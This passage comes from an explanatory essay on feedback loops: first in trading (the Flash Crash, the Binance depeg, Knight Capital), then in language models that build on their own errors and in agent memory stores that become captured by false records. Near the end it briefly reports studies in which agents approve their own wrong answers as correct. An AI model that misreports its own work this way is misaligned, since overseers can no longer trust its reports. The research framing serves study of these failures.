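The hot-potato figures don't measure m. Fast traders exchanged 135 contracts for each one they kept, but nobody knows how many of those trades would have happened without the program. The 2014 version of *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) gives a more useful number. During the 36 minutes of the fall and recovery, volume per minute was nearly eight times what it had been earlier in the day. If the loop had caused that entire increase and had run to completion, 1 / (1 − g) would be about 8, which makes the gain about 0.88.

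The average gain was probably lower than that, because other investors were also trading far more than usual. Net selling by long-term investors was about 15 times its level in the same thirteen minutes of the previous three days, and their net buying was about 10 times its level. But m would have changed constantly, so the gain could still have gone above 1 for a minute or two.

Even then, the program could sell no more than 75,000 contracts, whereas the two Amazon booksellers' prices had no ceiling. The loop could only make the program finish sooner, so any harm the loop did came from the speed of the sale, not its size.

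### Was the program to blame?

The day after the official report came out, CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, disputed the emphasis on the sale. It pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume, and less than 9% of the volume while the program was running. In the three and a half minutes before the market bottomed, when prices fell fastest, the program accounted for less than 5% of sales. It sold more than half of its contracts while the market was rising.

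The percentages of volume are weaker evidence than they look, for the same reason that volume was a misleading signal for the program. They compare contracts that someone wanted to sell with a total that counts the same contracts again each time dealers pass them back and forth. The official report's net figures exclude most of this repeat trading. While prices were falling, long-term sellers sold about 80,000 more contracts than they bought, and the program's 35,000 made up 44% of that. Long-term buyers took about 50,000, which left a gap of 30,000, less than the program sold.

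The figure of less than 5% is also consistent with the 9% rule if volume was climbing quickly. The program based its sales on the previous minute's volume, so if volume doubled from one minute to the next, it would sell only 4.5% of the current minute's total. But the program therefore lagged behind the market, and others made more than 95% of the sales in the worst few minutes.

CME Group's best point is that most of the sale took place during the recovery. A program that sells faster while prices rise cannot by itself explain why they fell. The exchange had an obvious interest in defending its market, but the official report's figures also show this timing.

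Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before, including the account on each side. They identified sixteen accounts as high-frequency traders and followed their holdings second by second. On the three earlier days, these traders as a group bought 32 more contracts in a second when the price rose by one tick, the smallest possible step, than in a second when it didn't move. Slower intermediaries instead bought when the price fell.

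The high-frequency traders did not significantly change this pattern as prices collapsed on 6 May. Their combined holdings never went much above 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000, and they did not try to. The crash could happen without any malfunction in their programs, because the same trading that only sped up small price movements on a calm day did much more damage when few other buyers were left.

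In the 2014 version of the study, Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by selling aggressively when buyers were running out. In the version accepted for publication, they say only that their analysis shows how holdings and prices moved together, but not which caused which, because each affects the other.

This study's agreement with the official report is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations. The report's account of the crash drew partly on the study's first draft, and all four authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors. Other researchers can't easily check the results, because the trading records are confidential and the CFTC closed off academic access to them after the first results appeared.

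Menkveld and Yueshen, in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, give arbitrageurs a larger role. The same basket of shares trades in several places, for example as E-minis in Chicago and as an S&P 500 fund on the stock exchanges. If the E-mini becomes too cheap, arbitrageurs normally buy it and sell the fund, so a seller in Chicago is in effect also selling to buyers elsewhere. Menkveld and Yueshen report what they call suggestive evidence that this link broke down during the crash and left the seller with only local buyers. An article about the research in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, adds that prices in different venues had diverged just before the crash, and that the shares whose prices diverged first were also the first to crash.

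This explanation is compatible with the loop. Arbitrage brings outside demand into the E-mini market, and without it, more of the volume is dealers reselling to each other. But the explanation makes the program's rule less important, because the same program might have done little harm if the arbitrageurs had kept trading.

Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023) compared the price falls in several crashes with those their model predicts from heavy selling. The fall in 2010 was somewhat larger than predicted, and they suggest that selling too rapidly may have made it worse. If they are right, the loop had some effect, since it could change only the speed of the selling. But a sale of that size would have lowered the price considerably even at a slower pace.

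The US government later alleged that Navinder Sarao, a trader working from London, had contributed to the crash by spoofing, or placing orders he intended to cancel. That would have been deliberate manipulation, although the false orders could also have scared off some of the buyers the program needed. Researchers still dispute how much difference he made.

There is good evidence that the loop existed. The program responded to volume, that volume included a great deal of reselling, and the sale finished about fifteen times faster than the earlier one. But the evidence that the loop caused most of the fall is much weaker, because none of these studies separates its effect from the effects of the sale itself, the missing arbitrageurs and the other frightened sellers.

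### Binance and the dollar that cost 65 cents

The second case involves a price instead of volume. On 10 October 2025, cryptocurrency prices crashed, and exchanges and lending platforms forcibly closed more than $19 billion of positions that traders had built with borrowed money. The figure comes from *Dune Digest 032* (Armani, 2025), a newsletter from a blockchain analysis company.

A trader who borrows from an exchange has to leave collateral with it. If the collateral becomes worth too little to cover possible losses, the exchange closes the trader's position and sells what it needs to. The collateral accepted by Binance, one of the largest cryptocurrency exchanges, included USDe, a token that is supposed to be worth one dollar, and WBETH and BNSOL, which represent holdings of the cryptocurrencies ether and solana.

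According to The Defiant's *Is Binance to Blame?*, Binance valued this collateral at the prices on its own market instead of those on other markets with more buyers and sellers. Suppose a trader deposited 10,000 USDe and needed collateral worth at least $7,500 to keep a position open. With USDe at one dollar, the deposit is enough. If USDe falls to 65 cents on Binance, the deposit counts as $6,500 and Binance closes the position, even if the trader could have sold the tokens elsewhere for almost $10,000.

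When Binance sells collateral on the same market it takes prices from, the forced sale lowers the price and reduces the value of everybody else's collateral. Binance then has to close more positions, which leads to more sales. At each step, its system treats the price as evidence of what the tokens are worth, although the exchange's own sales have helped to set it.

USDe's price fell to $0.65 on Binance but barely moved on Curve, a separate market where people trade such tokens directly on the blockchain. *Binance Assets Depeg Amid Market Volatility*, a post by the trading software company 1Token, records even larger gaps for the other two tokens. WBETH fell to about $431, while the ether behind it never went below $3,435. BNSOL fell to about $35, while solana stayed above $168.

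The difference between markets is the best evidence that the problem was with the price on Binance and not with USDe. If holders had learned that the token's issuer was running out of money, they would have sold USDe on Curve too. Haseeb Qureshi, a partner at the investment firm Dragonfly, blamed Binance's oracle, which supplies prices to the rest of the system.

Forced sales were probably not the only reason for the gap. Oramas (2025), in *Binance Pays $283M to Users After Temporary Depeg*, reports that the strain on Binance's systems shut out market makers, the firms that quote prices to buy and sell, and hindered arbitrage with other exchanges. Normally, a trader who saw USDe at 65 cents on Binance and a dollar on Curve would buy on Binance and sell on Curve until the gap closed. As in Chicago in 2010, without the traders who should have brought in outside demand, even a modest number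 of forced sales could move the price a long way. No public figures show how much of the fall came from forced sales and how much from voluntary ones.

### Which came first?

Some people blamed the whole crash on the collapse of the three tokens. Binance denied this in its *Statement on Recent Market Volatility and Latest Developments in User Protection Measures* (2025), mainly because of the timing. The Block's *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses* (2025) reports that, according to the exchange, the wider market hit its low between 21:20 and 21:21 UTC, while the severe falls in the tokens came after 21:36.

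If those times are right, the tokens cannot have caused the first and deepest part of the crash. But Binance benefits from this conclusion, and "severe" does not rule out smaller falls before 21:36. Armani says the collapse of USDe lasted about 90 minutes. CoinGape's *Binance to Compensate Users After Ethena’s USDe Depeg During Crypto Market Crash* reports that Binance offered compensation for a 40-minute period, from 21:36 to 22:16. A 90-minute collapse must have begun before that period or continued after it, unless the two accounts define a collapse differently.

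Binance also admitted that parts of its platform had failed briefly after 21:18, before the market reached its lowest point. The timing therefore doesn't rule out these failures as a cause, as it does the tokens. They may have contributed to both the wider crash and the gap in prices that followed.

It is also impossible to work out how much of the $19 billion the loop caused. Binance paid affected users $283 million, about 1.5% of that total, but the $283 million is a sum of losses on one exchange, while the $19 billion is the size of all the positions closed across the market. A trader with $1,000 of collateral can hold a $10,000 position, so a small loss of collateral can close a much larger position. The order of events does suggest that the loop's share was small, since many of the forced sales had probably happened by the time the wider market hit bottom.

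To compensate users, Binance had to decide which losses were its own fault. CoinGape reports that users who held one of the three tokens as collateral during the 40 minutes were to receive the difference between the price at which Binance closed them out and the market price at midnight UTC. The midnight price served as an estimate of what the tokens would have been worth without the collapse. A Binance executive explained in a message quoted in CoinGlass' *Binance to compensate some users after several markets depeg* that losses from ordinary market movements did not qualify.

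### The new pricing rule

Binance then changed the index it uses to value the tokens as collateral. It added each token's redemption price, which is what a holder receives for exchanging the token with the issuer, and set a minimum price for USDe. It also promised to review its risk settings more often.

A redemption price is evidence from outside the loop, because it doesn't depend on how many tokens Binance has just sold. Its effect depends on how much weight it has in the valuation. If the redemption price and the market price each counted for half, a market price of $0.65 and a redemption price of $1 would value USDe at $0.825. The trader with 10,000 USDe would have $8,250 of collateral and would keep the position. Each further one-cent fall on Binance's market would reduce the collateral's value by only half a cent per token, which would roughly halve the loop gain.

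The minimum price, by contrast, stops the loop completely once USDe reaches it, because further sales on Binance no longer affect the value of the collateral. But if USDe ever did become worthless, the exchange would still treat it as good collateral and could be left with the losses. Binance has to choose how far to trust a fall in its own prices, and trusting it too much or too little is expensive.

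Binance seems to have recognised part of the problem before the crash. 1Token notes that, only days earlier, the exchange had announced a plan to value WBETH and BNSOL by what they represent rather than by their market price.

### Knight Capital lost count

Trading systems need to use some information about their own trades. On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes because its software failed to count orders that it had already completed.

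According to the SEC's October 2013 order against Knight, the firm's router filled a customer's order by sending a series of smaller orders to the exchanges until it had bought or sold the right number of shares. It used a running total of its completed trades to determine when to stop. Before 1 August, a technician updated the software on seven of the firm's eight servers but missed the eighth, where some of the new orders activated code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Knight had since moved the running total to another part of the program, so the old code no longer received it and kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled.

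While handling 212 customer orders, the router made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks and left Knight with billions of dollars' worth of unwanted shares. In trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new software from the seven servers that had been working properly, which activated the old code there as well.

Knight's trades were large enough to move prices, but the router did not treat those movements as a sign of demand; it would have sent the same orders if prices had stayed still. The losses grew by an average of about $10 million a minute because the program kept running, not because one round of errors made the next round larger.

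A trading system therefore has to count its own trades when working out how much it has already bought or sold, but exclude them when estimating how much other people want to buy or sell. Knight's router failed to count its own trades. The mutual fund company's program in 2010 counted its sales correctly, so it stopped when it reached 75,000 contracts, but it failed to exclude those sales when estimating how much others wanted to trade.

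## Why does a language model build on its own earlier mistake?

A trading firm can keep a tally of its own orders, separate from everybody else's. A language model keeps no such tally while it writes. At each step it calculates how likely every possible next word is, given the words so far:

P(next word | all the words so far)

A language model picks a word (strictly, a token, which is a word or part of one), adds it to the context, and calculates again. If the model has just written something false, the next calculation processes it the same way as the user's question. Chat software labels each message with its speaker, but the label doesn't show whether the speaker knew the answer or guessed.

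Models learn this procedure mostly from text that people wrote. A person who starts an answer with "no" has usually thought of a reason already, so a reader can expect one to follow. A model may start with "no" without having worked anything out. It then conditions on its own "no" when it should treat the word as an intervention, which is the mistake the imitator made with the boxes.

### Defending a wrong answer

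*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 1,500 yes-or-no questions. The models had to decide whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had both represented a certain state and attended a certain college, or whether a list of flights connected two cities. Each question takes several steps to work out, but both models began more than 95% of their answers with "yes" or "no". ChatGPT was right on 40% of the questions and GPT-4 on 17%.

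When the models answered incorrectly, they also made false claims that supported the answer. GPT-4 answered that 9,677 is not prime and gave the factorization 13 × 745, which is actually 9,685. Zhang and colleagues then asked about each false claim alone in a new conversation, for example whether 9,677 is divisible by 13. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims, and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Most of the false claims therefore didn't come from a lack of knowledge. Zhang and colleagues think the models produced them because the claims fit the first word of the answer.

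Those percentages may overstate the influence of the first word, for two reasons. Checking one factor is easier than determining whether a number is prime. Also, the correct answer when judging a false claim was always "no", so a model that tended to say "no" would have scored well. But GPT-4 had no general tendency to say "no", since it wrongly answered "yes" to most of the questions about senators and flights.

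If the first word is the problem, the model should do better when it reasons before it answers. Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to each question. The models then got none of the senator questions wrong, at most 10% of the prime questions and at most 30% of the flight questions. But a false step in the reasoning could still lead to more false steps, and this happened in about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers.

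### Planted errors in a running sum

A model might also do worse late in a long task because the context has become long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses a task that separates the two causes. The models received a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn, they received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If "apple" is 17 and "grape" is −40, the total is 17 after the first word and −23 after the second. The models didn't need outside knowledge or a plan of their own.

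Nearly all of the models got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best of the first group, the 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would take 69 turns to reach that failure rate.

Sinha and colleagues then replaced the model's earlier answers with answers they had written, and varied the share that were wrong. They scored only the latest step, so a model that added the right number to a wrong total still got credit. Otherwise, a single wrong total would have made every later total count as an error.

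Sinha and colleagues compared accuracy at turn 100 after histories with different shares of planted errors. After a history without errors, accuracy was lower than at the start, which is the effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. The errors themselves must have caused this extra loss, because the histories were equally long and comparing the same turn rules out harder stretches of the task.

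Larger models performed better over many turns. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. But their performance also fell as the share of errors in the history rose, and Sinha and colleagues concluded that larger models are, if anything, more sensitive to such errors.

Developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results, to train thinking models to write out long reasoning before they answer. With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct one. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not have the same effect.

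Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning may shift a model away from producing the most likely continuation of a text and toward producing the correct answer. Or it may help that the software removes the models' reasoning from the context after each turn, so they start the next one afresh. The researchers read the reasoning and found that it did not refer back to the models' earlier answers.

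The task is artificial, so the researchers also read through records of failed agents that others had collected. They judged that the effect resembled about 20% of the failures on GAIA, a set of questions that require research with tools, 33% on a simulated shopping site, and 48% on simulated household tasks. These are rough estimates, because an agent that repeats a failed search may be copying its earlier mistake or may be unable to generate a better search.

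### A wrong draft in the prompt

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reached a less hopeful conclusion about thinking. They tested eleven reasoning models on eight sets of problems in mathematics, science, general knowledge, code and puzzles. Each model attempted the problems first without any earlier solutions in the prompt, and then with one or two wrong ones and an instruction to check each before writing a new solution. Accuracy was typically 10 to 20 percentage points lower with the wrong solutions in the prompt.

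These are some of the results for 21 problems from the 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, with 16 attempts at each:

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| GPT-5 | 91% | 85% | 86% |
| Nemotron-32B | 80% | 65% | 65% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50% | 37% | 41% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 59% | 21% | 25% |

Part of the loss comes from models that fail to notice the error and adopt the draft's answer. But accuracy still fell on most of the problem sets when Cheng and colleagues told the models that the draft was wrong. They also looked separately at attempts in which the model had correctly rejected the draft by itself, and found that this helped some models a great deal and others only a little. In those attempts, GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, was right 34% of the time on the tournament problems, compared with 59% without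 a draft. Nvidia's Nemotron models recovered much of their accuracy after rejecting the draft and sometimes did better than they had without one.

The new solutions also resembled the drafts. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24, and every solution can be drawn as a tree of operations. Cheng and colleagues counted the changes needed to turn one tree into another. Models given a wrong draft produced trees closer to the draft's tree than models without the draft did, even when the prompt included a warning that the draft was wrong.

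In one test, GPT-OSS-20B received its own previous solution, right or wrong, and tried to improve it over several rounds. Its accuracy gradually fell, so its revisions must have introduced more wrong answers than they corrected. When the model instead solved each problem several times separately and took the most common answer, its accuracy rose.

### How thinking can both work and fail

Both groups tested Qwen3 with thinking switched on, so the choice of models doesn't explain the disagreement. A history full of wrong totals didn't make it perform worse, but one wrong draft lowered the 32-billion-parameter version's score on the tournament problems by 13 points.

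The difference between the tasks probably explains it. In the running sum, the dictionary and all the words are still in the context, so a thinking model can redo the addition without looking at the old totals. Those totals are also bare numbers, with no reasoning for the model to imitate. A draft, by contrast, is a complete argument about the problem the model has to solve, and the prompt tells the model to go through it step by step. Mistakes in the drafts are also harder to spot, because Cheng and colleagues kept only problems that strong open models had sometimes solved and sometimes failed.

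Thinking therefore seems to protect a model when it can easily redo the work without its earlier answer, but less so when the model has to read a flawed argument first. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost little, at most about six points with a single draft, but Cheng and colleagues tested them only on competition mathematics, where Gemini started close to 100%.

The studies also differ in whose mistakes they give the models. Many of the drafts came from other models, and all of them appeared in the user's message. A drop in accuracy with these drafts shows that wrong text in the context does harm, whoever wrote it, but not that a model relies more on its own text than on text from other sources.

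### Cleaning up the context

The simplest remedy is to remove the earlier text. Sinha and colleagues let a model see only its most recent turns and found that it stayed accurate for longer as they shortened this window. The method suits a running sum because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns.

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) found that models often need little of what they wrote earlier in a conversation. They took conversations between people and chatbots, asked four models to write the next reply with different parts of the history removed or summarized, and had GPT-5 judge the results. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often gave better answers than keeping it in full. Removing the replies and keeping only the user's messages lowered quality slightly. Removing the user's earlier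 messages as well lowered quality much more.

In one conversation, a user asked for code to plot data with a method called UMAP and later switched to another method, t-SNE. The model copied a setting from its UMAP code that introduced a bug, but it wrote correct code when its earlier reply was left out of the context. Huang and colleagues used a language model to check for errors and habits carried over in this way, and the checking model flagged 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2 (14.3%).

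To rule out length as the cause, the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated code or encyclopedia passages of the same length and generated the flagged replies again. The errors disappeared in all 96 cases in the three most common categories. This rules out length, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because the new text contained none of the original errors for the model to carry over, and some of the errors might have disappeared on a second attempt anyway.

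Most of the replies treated as the model's own in this study also came from other chatbots, because the main comparison kept the replies from the original conversations. Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison with each model's own replies, and removing them often made little difference to quality. In a separate test, the user revealed school mathematics problems bit by bit, and the model lost accuracy over the conversation. Removing its replies recovered part of that loss.

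Asking a model to check itself is less reliable. When Sinha and colleagues told models to verify the running total on every turn, Google's Gemma 3 improved at first, then ran out of context because the checks were long. The thinking models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in the check.

Cheng and colleagues had the model clean up a draft before using it, either by rewriting it or by keeping only the steps that fit a strategy the model had made without seeing the draft. On the tournament problems, rewriting raised GPT-OSS-20B's score from 21% to 62%, slightly above its score without a draft. On a set of difficult science questions, rewriting raised its score from 17% to 33%, still below the 47% it scored without a draft. Filtering the steps instead raised it to 44%. Both methods at least double the computation required.

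They also trained GPT-OSS-20B to start over whenever it found an error in a draft. This raised its accuracy from 17.5% to 40.6% on one year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination, but only from 18.8% to 20.7% on the next year's. The trained model also became worse at using correct drafts, which matters because earlier work is often right, and a model that discards too much of it has to solve the same problem twice.

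### Three explanations

One explanation is that the model infers an unreliable author. Suppose that of 100 people who write lists of sums, 99 get 1% of their sums wrong and one careless person gets half wrong. Before we read a list, the chance that its first sum is wrong is 1.5%. If that sum is wrong, the odds that the careless person wrote the list rise from 1:99 to 50:99, and the chance of an error in the next sum rises to 17%. After two wrong sums, it is 48%.

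This is a good forecast for a reader, but a model that follows it when writing the next sum will make it come true. The running-sum experiment fits this explanation well. The planted errors contained no argument to defend or copy, yet they led to more errors. Larger models, which are better at predicting text, were at least as sensitive to them.

Zhang and colleagues proposed another explanation, pressure to be consistent. On this account, the model generates support for a particular claim it has already made, rather than becoming careless in general. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested this with questions about the latitude of cities. After a model had chosen one of two answers, a second prompt either showed or hid that answer, and in most cases added advice that supposedly came from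 another model. Gemma 3 changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was shown. It never changed its answer when the prompt showed the answer and gave no advice.

Seeing the answer also made the model more confident, although its own answer contained no new evidence and should have had a likelihood ratio of 1. The effect disappeared when the prompt credited the answer to another model, so it depends on whether the model takes the answer to be its own. The models also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them, so stubbornness alone doesn't explain their behavior.

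The remaining explanation is that a model copies the structure of whatever solution is in its context, including the faulty part. This fits the similar trees in the Game of 24 and the UMAP setting in the t-SNE code. Models may copy repairs in the same way. *When to Intervene?* (2026) reports that among agents that had recovered from one error, 76.0% recovered from a later error of the same type, but only 47.5% from one of a different type. If the agents had inferred that the text's author was careful, they should have improved on both types. But the gap could also arise because some types of error are easier to fix, so an agent that has fixed one is likely to fix another of the same type.

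Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, came close to separating copying from the other two explanations. They planted a false statement, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's reasoning and asked the model to check its work. They then repeated it word for word as a message from the user, the output of a tool or an entry in the system's memory. With the best of these labels, Llama 3.3 pointed out the error in arithmetic problems 87% of the time, up from never. Relabelling produced a significant improvement in ten of the twelve combinations of model and task. Repeating the statement under the model's own label hardly helped.

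However, relabelling barely changed final answers, because the models had often already worked out the right result without mentioning the error. Chen and colleagues also selected problems on which the models had failed to correct themselves, and used only 30 for each combination. But in another test, on problems that Qwen2.5 had originally solved, the model adopted a planted error about 83% of the time when it appeared in the model's own reasoning, and at most 3.3% of the time when it came from elsewhere. Because the error was worded identically in both cases, copying alone can't explain the difference.

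The gap was generally smaller for reasoning models. In a small test, one of them, DeepSeek-R1, pointed out the error every time, whatever the label. So there may be two separate effects: models accept text more readily when it is labeled as their own, and they copy from worked solutions. Training in reasoning may reduce the first effect much more than the second.

### An experiment that would separate them

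These studies used different tasks, models and measures, which makes it hard to compare the explanations directly. A better experiment would use one set of problems and put a wrong text in front of each. The text could appear under the model's name or someone else's, deal with the same problem or a different one, and contain full working or just an answer. The experimenters would record what kind of mistake followed as well as how often the model was wrong. The explanations predict different results:

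| Text before the problem | Unreliable author | Pressure to be consistent | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's wrong answers to other problems | More mistakes of all kinds | No change | Little change |
| The model's wrong answer to this problem, without working | More mistakes of all kinds | The same answer, with false support | Little change beyond repeating the answer |
| Someone else's full wrong solution to this problem | Little change | Little change | A new solution with similar faults |

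Each version would have to run with thinking switched on and off, and on problems that the model can usually solve alone.

The result would affect what to delete from a context. If copying causes most of the harm, a system should remove the working and could keep the conclusion, but if pressure to be consistent causes most of it, the system has to remove the conclusion. Huang and colleagues' one-sentence summaries usually drop the working and keep the conclusion. Their success is some evidence that copying is the main cause, although shorter replies also leave less text to distract the model.

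## What happens when an agent saves its conclusions and reads them back?

Clearing a model's earlier replies from its context doesn't help if the agent has already saved their content. Many agents keep a memory store, a collection of records that outlasts the conversation. When given a new task, the agent searches the store, reads the records it finds, and saves its answer as another record.

Suppose an office assistant misreads an invoice and records that a supplier allows 60 days for payment instead of 30. A week later it retrieves the record, repeats the 60 days in an email, and saves a summary of the email. Two records now give the wrong term. The assistant is more likely to find one of them next time, and if it finds both, it may mistake them for independent sources that agree.

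### Ten records about an invented company

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, ran this cycle for 150 rounds per run. (They are a different team from the one that relabelled planted errors.) Each run used one figure for an invented company, such as 68.91 million for Baldrix Holdings, and a false version that differed in one digit. The store began with ten records, of which either one or nine gave the false figure.

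In each round, a model read eight records picked at random, answered a plain question about the figure, and added its answer to the store. The software never deleted anything, and the prompt included no warning about errors. The companies were fictional, so the models couldn't have learned the figures in training. The model itself wrote every false record after the first ten. The main runs used five fairly small models from Google, Microsoft, IBM, Mistral and Alibaba.

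Two quantities describe what happens. The false share, f, is the fraction of records in the store that are false. The copy function, γ, gives the probability that the model writes a false answer when a given fraction of the records it retrieves are false. If γ(3/8) is 0.2, a model that retrieves three false records and five true ones writes a false answer 20% of the time.

Averaging γ over all the mixtures that a random draw can produce gives p, the chance that the next record is false. If the store has n records, the next one changes the false share by an average of

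(p − f) / (n + 1)

The share therefore tends to rise when the model writes falsehoods more often than the store already contains them.

### The 1/k threshold

When false records are rare, whether they spread depends on one value of the copy function: the chance that the agent repeats a falsehood when exactly one of the records it retrieves is false. If an agent retrieves eight records from a store of 100 that contains one false record, it has an 8% chance of retrieving the false one. If it repeats the falsehood in a quarter of those cases, 2% of its new records are false, and the false share of the store rises from 1%. At a repeat rate of 5%, only 0.4% of new records are false, and the share falls.

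The break-even point is one time in eight. For k retrieved records, it is

γ(1/k) = 1/k

which makes the loop gain k × γ(1/k), as long as the model writes no falsehoods when everything it has read is true.

An agent that retrieves one record and always repeats it is exactly at the threshold. It behaves like the urn model of police patrols in two districts with equal crime rates. An urn that starts with one false record in ten has about a 1 in 500 chance of ending up mostly false. Chen and colleagues ran this case, and no run ended with more than half of the store's records false, which they call capture.

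Runs that started with a single false record ended in capture more often when the models retrieved eight records (53%) than when they retrieved one, presumably because the models repeated a lone false record more than one time in eight. The rate was 40% with two records and 23% with four, so it did not rise steadily with the number retrieved.

### Why the average misleads

In the first 15 runs that started with nine false records out of ten, the average final false share was 50%, but almost every store ended up either mostly right or almost entirely wrong. Eight runs ended with between 7% and 31% of their records false, and six with between 94% and 99%. The remaining run ended at 51%, and its share was still falling. In a larger set of 220 runs, about 8% ended close to the average.

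An agent that reads three records and follows the majority can push its store away from an even mix of true and false. If 60% of the store is false, the chance that at least two of the three records are false is 64.8%, so the false share tends to rise; if 40% is false, the chance is 35.2%, and the share tends to fall. By contrast, when Chen and colleagues replaced the model with a coin that came up false 30% of the time regardless of the records, 113 of 300 runs ended in the middle range, which had been nearly empty with the model.

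The real models treated true and false claims less evenly than the majority rule did. Over most of the range, four of the five wrote falsehoods at a lower rate than the store contained them, so their stores should have become more accurate on average. Yet 173 of the 220 runs ended in capture. The first few answers seem to matter most. In 12 of the first 15 runs, the share of falsehoods had moved toward its final outcome by the third round.

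In two runs with Google's Gemma 3, seven of the first eight records were false. One run began with a true answer, wrote the truth 148 times out of 150, and ended with 6.9% of its records false. The other began with a false answer and ended with 99.4% false, the highest share possible because one of the original ten records was true and couldn't be deleted. The two runs concerned different invented companies, so chance may not explain the whole difference.

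A simulation that replaced each model with its copy function reproduced the capture rates fairly well, but only when the function was based on enough topics. For Gemma 3, the simulation gave 61% against an actual 68%, while a function based on three topics had given 9%. Chen and colleagues have no theory of why the runs divide so early. They expected outcomes to vary less when stores began with more records, but the spread hardly changed when they increased the starting number from 10 to 80.

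If a store never deletes anything, the true records remain in it after capture. With 90% of the records false, four of the models gave the right answer on 18% of single attempts. Given eight attempts, each with a freshly drawn set of records, they answered 69% of the questions correctly at least once. But a user who asks once will usually get a wrong answer, and a user who asks eight times can't tell which of the conflicting answers to believe.

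### Real capitals and larger models

Models repeated falsehoods less often when they had already learned something about the subject. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 36 facts about capitals from Wikidata, a public database, using another real capital as each falsehood. When every retrieved record was false, the models repeated the falsehood 71% of the time for the facts they had learned least well and 41% for those they had learned best, compared with 100% for the invented companies.

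Chen and colleagues could still use the threshold to predict whether the false share would end higher or lower than it began. For runs that started with one false record in ten, they were right in 353 of 360 runs on real facts and 39 of 40 on invented companies. These scores would mean less if most runs moved in the same direction, because always guessing that direction would also score well. A rise also doesn't necessarily mean capture, since an increase from 10% to 15% counts as a rise.

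They expected fewer than half of the runs with frontier models, the most capable ones available, to end in capture. Their abstract gives a rate of 0.850, including all 20 runs with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper's summary figure shows 0.786, possibly by mistake, since that is also the rate for the five smaller models. Both rates are well above what they predicted, but Sonnet 4.5 is now an old model.

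### Other kinds of memory store

Most real agents use a search program that ranks records by how closely they match the question, rather than picking records at random. When Chen and colleagues switched to a common program of this type, capture fell from 53% to 3% in stores that started with one false record in ten, but rose from 93% to 100% in stores that started with nine in ten.

In a check, the search program returned the same eight records on 59 consecutive rounds, so the model's new answers could not influence what it returned. The store kept moving in its initial direction. The program also couldn't favour the true figure, because the question contained neither figure and both kinds of record matched it equally well. A different search program, or falsehoods worded differently from the truth, could change this result.

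The 99.4% ceiling and the guarantee that the truth survives also depend on the store never deleting or overwriting anything. An agent that replaces old records can lose the truth altogether, or it can remove a falsehood. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) examines agents that rewrite a single summary after every step. In one run that the paper traces claim by claim, wrong claims persisted even after the agent had made observations that should have corrected them. This shows that wrong claims can persist, but one run is not enough to estimate how often they do.

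### From a bad record to a wrong answer

Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *MemDoctor*, studied a more realistic store, the notes an assistant keeps over many conversations that include pictures. In one example, the assistant labels a photo of a wallflower as frangipani. When later asked which photos show frangipani, it finds its own label, cites it as evidence, and returns the wallflower photo.

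The assistant, which used a small, four-billion-parameter model, got 467 questions wrong. For each one, the researchers corrected the output of one stage at a time to see which correction fixed the answer. This identified a source for 394 failures, and 62% of those began before the assistant started to answer: 34% in retrieval, 18% in writing the original note, and 10% in updating it.

They also planted errors in the notes behind questions that the assistant had answered correctly. Because any change to the notes can alter later answers by chance, they made a second version of each store in which they only reordered the sentences. After the planted errors, 267 answers became wrong. Restoring the one missing or altered fact corrected 209 of them. Another 55 were chance changes or also occurred in the reordered version, and three stayed wrong.

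The 209 cases are good evidence that a single bad record can cause a wrong answer while appearing to support it. They don't show how often planted errors do harm, because the 267 excludes questions the assistant still got right. Planted errors did the most harm when no other record contained the same fact. The assistant's notes came from conversations, not from its earlier answers, so the experiment tests how memory affects answers but not what happens when those answers are saved back to memory.

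### Grading its own work

Chen and colleagues put the first false records in the store themselves, but an agent can also add one on its own if it makes a mistake and judges it a success. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) studied agents that save a grade with every answer. In ordinary use, the correct answer is rarely available for comparison, so the agent or a similar model does the grading. On factual questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 31% of its own wrong answers, GPT-5.4 approved 41%, and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini approved 54%.

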